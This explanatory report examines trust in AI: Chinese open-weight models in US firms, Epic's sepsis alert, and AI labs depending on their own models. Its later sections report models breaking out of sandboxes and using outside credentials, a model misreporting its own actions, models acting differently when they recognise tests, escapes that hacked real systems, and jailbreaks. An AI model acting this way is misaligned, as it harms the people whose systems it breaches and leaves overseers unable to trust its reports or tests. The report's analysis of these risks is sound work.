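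The chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", a record that would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. It is one of 12 recommendations, along with a standard for recording where models come from, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). For Cursor, a useful entry would state that Anysphere made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot AI model, and give the version and date. If researchers then found a serious fault in Kimi K2.5, every company with that entry would know to test for it.

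Such a record would be useful even to buyers with no particular fear of China, since any model can turn out to have a fault. But it relies on sellers to fill it in honestly, and a seller can leave out its base model. Buyers could make a false entry a breach of contract, which would give sellers some reason to be honest. The rules would also have to settle how distant a connection counts. For example, a developer might use a Chinese model only to write practice questions for training an American one, and the finished product would contain none of the Chinese model's weights.

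### What the DeepSeek ban covers

Federal contractors already have to trace DeepSeek's models. On 24 July 2026 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, ordered civilian agencies to stop buying the Chinese developer's products and to remove any they had. He used the 2018 supply-chain law that the Pentagon also used against Anthropic. The order does not cover national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence have issued separate orders, which Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes as narrower than the civilian one.

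The civilian order also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek. Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied such a product or used one in their government work, and must report any they find within three business days (The Legal 500, *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*, 2026). The government published the order only on 20 October, so contractors may have been breaking it for three months without knowing. A bill of materials would make the inquiry much quicker.

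The ban doesn't cover most of the uses in the House report, because it doesn't apply to Qwen or Kimi, or to a private company's work outside its government contracts. The chairmen want to extend the federal ban to all Chinese-developed models, with a narrow system of waivers, and to keep these models out of high-risk work in critical infrastructure.

Some of Mullin's reasons apply only to DeepSeek's own online service. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reported his objections that DeepSeek collects personal information from users and stores data in China, where the government can demand it. An agency that ran a downloaded copy on its own isolated server would avoid both problems. The order also raises the possibility that the models themselves contain malware or other weaknesses, which would matter wherever they ran. A complete ban is easier to enforce than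 a rule that depends on how each office has set up its servers, and it probably disrupts agencies little if few of them had built much on DeepSeek. An equally broad rule would be more disruptive for a company in DoorDash's position.

Agencies could ask for an exception or for more time, for instance if removal would interrupt critical work. The order also encourages them to monitor network traffic and keep better logs until they have removed everything.

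### Is this another Huawei?

The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

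That programme went slowly, partly for lack of money. Congress provided $1.9 billion at the end of 2020, which covered about 40% of the costs the Federal Communications Commission had approved. It added the remaining $3 billion or so in December 2024, 12 years after the committee's warning.

The comparison is a fair account of how cheap foreign technology spreads, but it is a much weaker guide to the cost of removing it, at least for now. A carrier replacing a radio on a rural tower has to buy a new one and send a crew to install it, often while keeping the old network running. DoorDash expected to replace its most deeply embedded Chinese model within six months and most of the others almost at once. It can also afford the change without help from Congress, which many rural carriers could not.

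As the chairmen argue, the technology may be harder to find this time. A carrier knows where its towers are, but a pharmacy may not know that it has anything to replace if it bought its chatbot from a software company that adapted someone else's model.

Removing these models could also take longer if companies embed more of them. A team that needs six months to replace each embedded model would take five years to replace ten, one after another. Companies therefore have good reason to limit how many systems they tune to a single model, and to keep the tests they would need to replace it.

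Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a similarity in business strategy: Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the services around them, and customers come to depend on those services. Such dependence would be closer to the Huawei case, because the customer would have an ongoing relationship with the supplier. Airbnb and DoorDash have avoided it so far by running Qwen and other models without buying anything from the developers.

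### How good is the evidence of a security risk?

Uren finds the House report "a bit handwavy" about the dangers to companies that use the models. The chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave. Uren replies that any AI system may have risks that are hard to detect and that organisations should allow for them wherever a model comes from. An article from the think tank Brookings similarly says that supporters of restrictions cite "little to no supporting evidence" of a threat to national security.

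There is some evidence, though, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which reported in September 2025 that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. The test is more than a year old and is weak evidence about Qwen or Kimi today, but it measured a weakness that a customer would care about. DoorDash's approach should help with this weakness, since a separate check can still block an action that a hijacked model proposes.

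Independent researchers have also found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a politically sensitive topic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This may be an accidental result of training the models to avoid such topics. The finding still supports the chairmen's point about evaluations, because a company testing a programming model would have little reason to mention Tibet.

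Tests can easily miss rare faults in any model. If one request in 10,000 sets off a fault, a test of 1,000 typical requests has about a 90% chance of missing it. At Airbnb's volume of 80,000 exchanges a day, the same fault would appear about eight times daily. Uren is right that an American model could have such a fault too. Customers need to know whether Chinese models have more of them or worse ones, but the public evidence isn't good enough to show this for most models in use.

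The House report also contains evidence about other dangers. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies said the developers had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

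If true, the accusation is a reason to doubt the developers' honesty, but it doesn't show that Airbnb's assistant will harm a guest. The accusation may matter more for the quality of future models. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, so if American laboratories stop it, customers may not get the regular improvements they count on from China.

NIST has also identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber operations. An American developer reported that it could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and Bot Mutiny cites an estimate that someone could cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95% to 3–6% for about $4,400. This is alarming, but the danger comes from attackers who download the model, and they could still do so if every American company stopped using Chinese AI.

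### A better American model

Uren thinks the larger risk is that American developers fail to compete, and praises the chairmen's proposal for a national programme to build open-weight models. The government would supply computing power and shared testing, arrange lawful access to leading American models for training, and buy some of the results. American companies such as Meta and Nvidia already make open-weight models, but the best American one came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models.

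In the decision model's earlier example, an organisation with no exit cost should leave once the yearly chance of a serious failure passes 5%. If a good American model halved the Chinese model's advantage, that threshold would fall to 2.5%, and companies would choose to drop Chinese models over smaller doubts. A ban would also make them leave, but they would have to pay more or accept a worse model.

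A ban on private use would also be difficult to impose. Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC that it could conflict with constitutional protection of free speech, since the models are freely available online. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, preferred setting rules for government contractors and publishing findings about the models' risks. An article in Just Security also argues against both banning the models and ignoring the danger, and recommends that the government gather better evidence. Such evidence would help companies directly, since few can afford to test every new release for rare faults.

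American developers have commercial reasons not to publish their best models, including the fear that competitors will distil them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting laboratories cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. The schedule matters because companies that adapt a model want to know it will have a successor. An American model would still need the checks that DoorDash applies to Chinese ones, because its weights would be just as hard to interpret.

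Moolenaar and Garbarino have little time left to pursue any of this as chairmen. Democrats won the House in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and will choose the committees' new leaders in January.

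## Hospitals and the Epic sepsis alert

American hospitals that came to distrust a widely used sepsis alert could see within days which patients had developed sepsis. This made the alert easier to check than a Chinese model, which may have a rare hidden fault that the company running it can't easily detect.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs are easy to mistake for other conditions, and doctors still use several competing definitions.

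### An alert inside the patient record

Epic Systems sells electronic health records, the software in which hospital staff read patients' notes, order tests and record treatment. Hospitals that use it have 56.9% of the country's beds, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. In 2018 Epic released a model that uses each patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. If the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to consider treatment. A hospital can also run the model silently, storing scores without showing them to anyone.

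A hospital can switch off the alert and keep using the rest of Epic's record system, with doctors and nurses looking for sepsis as they did before. Leaving Epic's record system would be an enormous project, judging by the work of moving to it. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 Epic updates in 30 days* reports that UPMC, a health system in Pittsburgh, had to transfer 6 million patient records from nine older systems when it made that move.

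The University of Michigan switched the alert off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses said it was going off too often. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later found that daily alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's, rose by 43% around the start of the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. The study didn't measure how many of the alerts were correct, but even correct alerts are little help if staff have no time to respond to them.

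### What the Michigan researchers found

Karandeep Singh, who chaired the Michigan health system's committee on machine learning, had noticed that no one had independently tested the model. In June 2021 Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63.

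The share of sepsis cases the alert catches depends on the score threshold, so a hospital can't work it out from the AUC alone. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). It missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, although it generated alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic's figures were so much better. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. Singh accepted that Epic had done its analysis correctly but thought it had chosen the wrong definition.

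Another Michigan study, published in 2024, supported this explanation. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole stay, but only 53% of the time when they used only scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture. By then the clinician already suspected an infection, so an alert would have come too late to help much.

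### How many patients staff had to check

In the 2021 study, the model generated alerts in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Staff who checked each of these patients once would have needed about 8 checks (6,971 ÷ 843) to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15, but Singh's own figure was also 8. Checking patients at random would have taken about 15 checks per case, so the alert roughly halved the work of finding the third of cases it caught.

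All but 183 of those 843 patients received antibiotics promptly anyway, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up. According to Healthcare Innovation, staff would need to make 109 checks per case if they responded every time a score was above the threshold and wanted to find sepsis that would begin within four hours.

### Epic's reply and the new version

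Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and hadn't tuned the model to their hospital. It also said customers had "complete transparency" into the model and that the 183 patients were people staff might otherwise have missed (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

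Epic can fairly point to the 183 patients, since finding even a few people whose treatment is late could save lives. The objection about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would have missed more. The AUC would have stayed the same, because it covers every possible threshold.

Epic could also argue that hospitals needed an alert and that the usual alternative was worse. Many had relied on a checklist called SIRS, which patients can meet for ordinary reasons such as being in labour. In Epic's own analysis, the model caught more sepsis than SIRS while alerting for 27% fewer patients, its director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. If that is right, a hospital that went back to SIRS would have had more false alarms.

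Epic released a second version to customers in August 2022. It adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and failing organs, and Epic began recommending that each hospital train the model on data from its own past patients before using it. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* called this a major shift. The new version also replaced the original's fixed formula with a large set of decision trees.

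These changes addressed the main criticisms. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that development began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study can't have prompted Epic to start. It may still have influenced Epic's later work, and it gave hospitals a reason to ask for something better.

### Tests of the new version

Three studies published in 2026 tested the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues) covered 227,091 visits at four health systems that had fitted the model to their own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues) covered 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, where a locally trained copy ran silently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level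 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues) tested the general version, without local training, at three hospitals in the Boston area.

| Test | Version | AUC | Cases caught | Patients checked per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | Original | 0.63 | 33% | 8 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | New, fitted locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 4–8 |
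| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | New, fitted locally | 0.89 | 82% | 9 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | New, general | 0.86 | 62% | 7 |

Staff still have to check several patients to find one case, but the new version catches about two or more times the share of cases that the old one did. Part of the apparent improvement comes from the mix of patients. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom were easy to rule out. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75.

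The study of four health systems offers the fairest comparison because the original model kept scoring the same patients in the background. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. When the new version detected a case, its score typically passed the threshold between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted, depending on the site.

The 60% in the table overstates the new version's performance, however. The new version's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour with no blood count available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of cases there.

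The false alarm rate also looks worse to the people who receive the alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when counting each patient once, but 24 when counting every prediction separately, with an AUC of 0.62. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence the alert just before the patient developed sepsis. Local training might improve these results, but a hospital that plans to silence alerts should test the system with the silencing turned on.

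### Why testing worked here

Hospitals mostly distrusted the alert's competence, which they could measure. Sepsis is common enough that a large hospital sees hundreds of cases in a few months, and it leaves evidence in patient records, such as test results and prescriptions. The Pentagon had no comparable way to test whether Anthropic might one day object to a mission.

The researchers also didn't have to rely on Epic for the results. Their hospitals already had the model's scores and the patients' records, so they could choose their own definition of sepsis and look for cases the model missed. This independence made the new version's good results more credible, which helped Epic. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.89. Hospitals therefore have more reason to believe Epic's figures now than they had in 2021, at least for this model.

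Testing the model locally (local validation) was useful even after others had tested it elsewhere. A study of nine hospitals found that the original version performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once (University of Michigan IHPI, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Its AUC in those hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). With the new version, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold, but it could set its own without waiting for Epic to change the model.

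Mass General Brigham ran a careful local test of the model before deciding whether to show clinicians any alerts. The team trained the model on about 250,000 visits from 2023, then ran it silently from March to August 2024 without changing it. They compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis and checked a random sample of 35 patient records to make sure their software was applying the definitions correctly.

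Smaller hospitals may lack staff who can do this work, and many health systems install such models without testing them locally. Epic's repaired version also helps only the hospitals that adopt it. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### What hospitals did about the alert

STAT reports that some hospitals turned off the original alert because it fired so often, but doesn't name them. Michigan is the clearest documented case of a pause. It later resumed using the original model for alerts, then replaced it with the new version in November 2024.

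Other hospitals bought a substitute. MemorialCare, a health system in California, installed an alert from the company Bayesian Health in its existing health record system. Its physician leader, James Leo, said the alert was more than twice as sensitive as the previous tool, which he didn't name (MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026)). In May 2026 Bayesian's product became the first continuous AI sepsis monitor cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This type of clearance means the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale (CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*), so a hospital still needs to test the product on its own patients.

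Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, kept Epic's model and added nurses who supported the wards remotely. Ochsner (2024) reported in an award application that its main measure of sepsis deaths, adjusted for patients' risk, fell by nearly 20% in 2023. The nurses may have caused much of this fall, but other changes that year could also have contributed.

Hospitals have meanwhile come to depend more on some kind of sepsis alert. International guidelines recommend screening for sepsis, and American federal programmes encourage hospitals to use prediction tools. Wong and colleagues write that the ideal comparison would have run both versions silently at the same time, but this was "not feasible" because the hospitals relied on the models for patient care. A hospital that wants a clean test should therefore run it before staff start to rely on the alerts, as Mass General Brigham did.

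### What local testing can't settle

Once an alert is in use, it affects the outcomes researchers use to judge its accuracy. It may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Because these orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, the patient is then more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct. An alert can also lead to treatment that prevents organ failure, which makes a useful alert look like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely.

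Even an accurate alert may not benefit patients. None of the three 2026 studies measured whether the new version reduced deaths. To find out, hospitals could introduce it ward by ward in random order and compare death rates with and without it.

Rare outcomes are harder to study. TechTarget reports that Epic's separate model for children caught only 36% of sepsis cases in eight New York emergency departments. The researchers found just 189 cases in 166,943 visits, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 43%. The departments averaged about 24 cases each. If one with that many cases had tested the model alone and found the same 36%, the plausible range would have been roughly 17% to 55%, too wide to show whether the model caught more than half of cases or fewer than a fifth.

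Even the largest of these tests could miss a fault that is rarer than sepsis. A fault that never appeared in 227,091 visits could still occur as often as once in about 76,000. A hospital can accept that uncertainty in a sepsis alert, because clinicians still examine the patient and the alert doesn't treat anyone. It would be harder to accept in a system that prescribed drugs without review.

Silent testing also relies on the model behaving the same way in use as in the test. Epic's model does, since it calculates the same score from the same record whether or not anyone will see the score. Hospitals can't assume this of every AI system, because some language models behave differently when their input looks like a test.

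## AI developers that rely on their own models

Unlike Epic's sepsis model, the language models that write much of AI laboratories' own software may recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that this possibility was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The company still uses Claude in every part of its business, including building the next Claude.

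### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

In an October 2026 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The figure comes from Anthropic's internal records, which no outside body has checked. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company did not define a contribution, which could be a single line or a large set of changes. It also did not disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without human editing. Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool, so a high figure helps it market the product.

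The share of code that AI writes can overstate how much it speeds up the work. An October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation group METR later estimated the speed-up in AI research inside Anthropic at a factor of about 1.9, which is consistent with that guess.

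Anthropic's other headline figure is that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. Anthropic estimated it by having its own models rate the work, so it will be too high if those models exaggerate AI's part in a project. Anthropic also reported that Claude collaborated on about 90% of its staff's work and that more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

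The volume of code is a better guide to dependence, meaning what would happen if Claude stopped. Anthropic's engineers each added more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At 45 times the earlier rate, an engineer who added 100 lines a day in 2024 would now add 4,500, and someone who can carefully read 200 lines an hour would need more than 22 hours to read one day's output. People can direct this work and check parts of it, but they would struggle to take over code that nobody has read in full.

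*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem outside engineering. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so staff build tools to monitor the agents instead. Junior technical jobs have also become a smaller share of the company's hiring. It still has many engineers who learned to program without AI, but it is training fewer people to succeed them, as in the earlier example of the department that loses its skills through staff turnover.

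Since April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more each month than its staff costs, excluding pay in shares (Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Those prices differ from what the computing costs Anthropic, but the comparison gives some idea of how much capacity the company uses itself when it could sell it.

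### Refusing to release a model and withdrawing one

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model described its own actions inaccurately. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

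OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked it second among all models. OpenAI had gone without a new flagship for some weeks longer than it planned, but it still had one of the highest-ranked models. Customers had nothing to rebuild because none of them had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra.

A developer can refuse to sell a model and still let its own staff use it. Jain told reporters that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower one for models it keeps in-house. One reason for a lower standard is that a laboratory can watch its own staff's use more closely than a customer's. But a model used in-house may be working on the code that trains and monitors its successors. In October 2026, METR reported finding gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal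 agents.

Withdrawing a model that customers already use is more disruptive. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release, because someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards (thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The order, an export-control directive, also covered Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said rival models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. The order was meant to improve security, but it also took away a tool that companies were using to find flaws in their own code (Fortune, 2026).

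Fable 5 was back in use by July, when DoorDash described using it for its harder code reviews. Customers had only three days to build on the model before it was suspended. If Anthropic had to withdraw a model after a year, many customers would be in the position the Pentagon was in with Claude. The Fable case also shows only what a government can force a developer to do, because the distrust came from the government and Anthropic disagreed with it.

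### The previous model as a substitute

A laboratory that distrusts its newest model can return to the previous one instead of giving up AI altogether. It then loses only the newer model's advantage over the older one, plus the time and effort of switching. Suppose the newest model makes research 1.9 times as fast as working without AI, and the previous one makes it 1.7 times as fast. Going back one model slows research by about 11%, whereas giving up AI slows it by about 47%. The 1.7 is invented, but the difference between successive models should usually be modest when a company releases them often. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 at the beginning of September and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks later.

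Anthropic already falls back on older models for single requests. When the safeguards on Fable 5.2 block a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older Opus model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Staff and customers also know how to use the previous model, and they wrote most of their instructions for it or a similar model. But the gap widens with time, and a laboratory that stayed on an old model for a year while its rivals moved on would lose far more than 11%.

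The bigger difficulty is that the previous model may have the same fault. Two models in a family usually share much of their training data, their training methods and the tests they had to pass. The older model may also have produced or graded some of the newer one's training material. Anthropic warned investors that its models could copy flaws into later models that would be "difficult to detect or remediate" (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). If a flaw in Mythos 5.2 came from Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would take on the burden of switching back without removing the flaw.

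The older model may even be worse. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment). The models could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
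| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

If Anthropic came to distrust Mythos 5.2 for some other reason and went back to Mythos 5, it would get a model that broke this rule about 13 times as often. OpenAI's position was easier, because the faults it found in GPT-6.1 Astra were less pronounced in the previous model.

A laboratory could instead switch to another developer's model, as the Pentagon did, but it would have to send its confidential research to a competitor. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own servers, but that model would be less capable. Even that model might not be fully independent, since American agencies allege that several Chinese developers trained their models on Claude's answers.

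### Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2

Anthropic publishes a long assessment of the danger from its models and updates it when it releases a new model. The main concern is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want. The August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. Others are that the known misalignment would cause little harm, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour in general, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it did.

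Until that summer, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low. It raised the rating to low because of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It kept the rating at low for Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that the new model's greater ability to act covertly weakened parts of the case against hidden misalignment, but concluded that the remaining evidence was strong enough.

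Updating an old argument saves work and makes the changes easy to see. But the company can dismiss each change as too small to matter, a weakness thezvi also raises. If the risk rose by 20% with every release, no single increase would look alarming, but after ten releases the risk would be about six times as high. Anthropic could guard against this by announcing in advance what result would make it abandon each claim.

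Part of Anthropic's case is that its earlier models turned out not to have severe hidden misalignment, so similar new ones probably don't either. This is reasonable evidence, but by the same reasoning, if Anthropic discovered such a problem in Mythos 5.2, it would have to reconsider the older models just when it wanted to fall back on one of them.

Some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but said it was uncertain. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. That would be an improvement, because public evidence on how far AI runs AI research now depends almost entirely on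 "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* puts it.

Release standards depend on the company's own judgement of whether a model has met them. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has to treat a model differently once it observes or expects AI to double the pace of its AI research progress. In August it did not believe that AI had done so (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026)), and it reached the same view of Mythos 5.2 in November. METR's best estimate of the speed-up was a factor of 1.88, for a somewhat newer internal model, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so the evidence did not rule out a doubling. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models.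 thezvi thought current evidence was already enough to meet it.

The threshold concerns speed, but it is also relevant to dependence, because the more a model speeds up research, the more the laboratory loses by switching it off.

Anthropic also increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits of Claude, and the August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Automation lets the company examine far more behaviour than people could review. But if the model doing the checking has the same blind spot as the model under test, neither the checks nor Claude's review will reveal it. Checks by another developer's model, or by people on a random sample, would be less likely to fail in the same way.

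### Why a test counts for less if the model recognises it

Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is harmful. The developer has a test that a harmless model always passes and that catches a harmful one 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 1%. Now suppose a harmful model would recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever it did. The test would then catch it only 18% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance that the model is harmful only from 10% to about 8%.

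More tests of the same kind don't necessarily help. If a model recognises that one simulated office with easily found passwords is a test, it may well recognise similar ones too. The 1,800 sandbox scenarios are therefore weaker evidence than 1,800 independent observations would be.

Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of a test affected what Mythos 5.2 did. An investigator reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, using tools that examine a model's internal activity. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases an early version considered that it might be in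 an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). The 43% and 96% figures are compatible because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it.

cheema's main complaint is that the 43% figure doesn't measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. A model that identifies a scenario as a test may behave better than usual. It may also take a password it would otherwise leave alone, because it treats the scenario as a puzzle in which nobody can get hurt. The 3.1% figure for Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox could therefore be too low or too high. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how often the model misbehaved in transcripts with high awareness scores and in those with low ones, although the two sets of scenarios might differ in other ways.

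Anthropic also reviews transcripts from inside the company and monitors the model during training. Real work is better evidence than an artificial scenario, provided the model can't tell which parts of its work anyone will read. Real work is less useful for learning how the model acts in rare situations, such as when it has an opportunity to copy itself to an outside server, because these may not come up in a month of ordinary programming.

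Some of the most persuasive evidence has come from accidents. Beginning in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another accessed an Australian health database. Such incidents show that models can break into real systems outside a test, but the developer learns this only after someone else has been harmed.

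### Would a developer stop using a model that meant harm?

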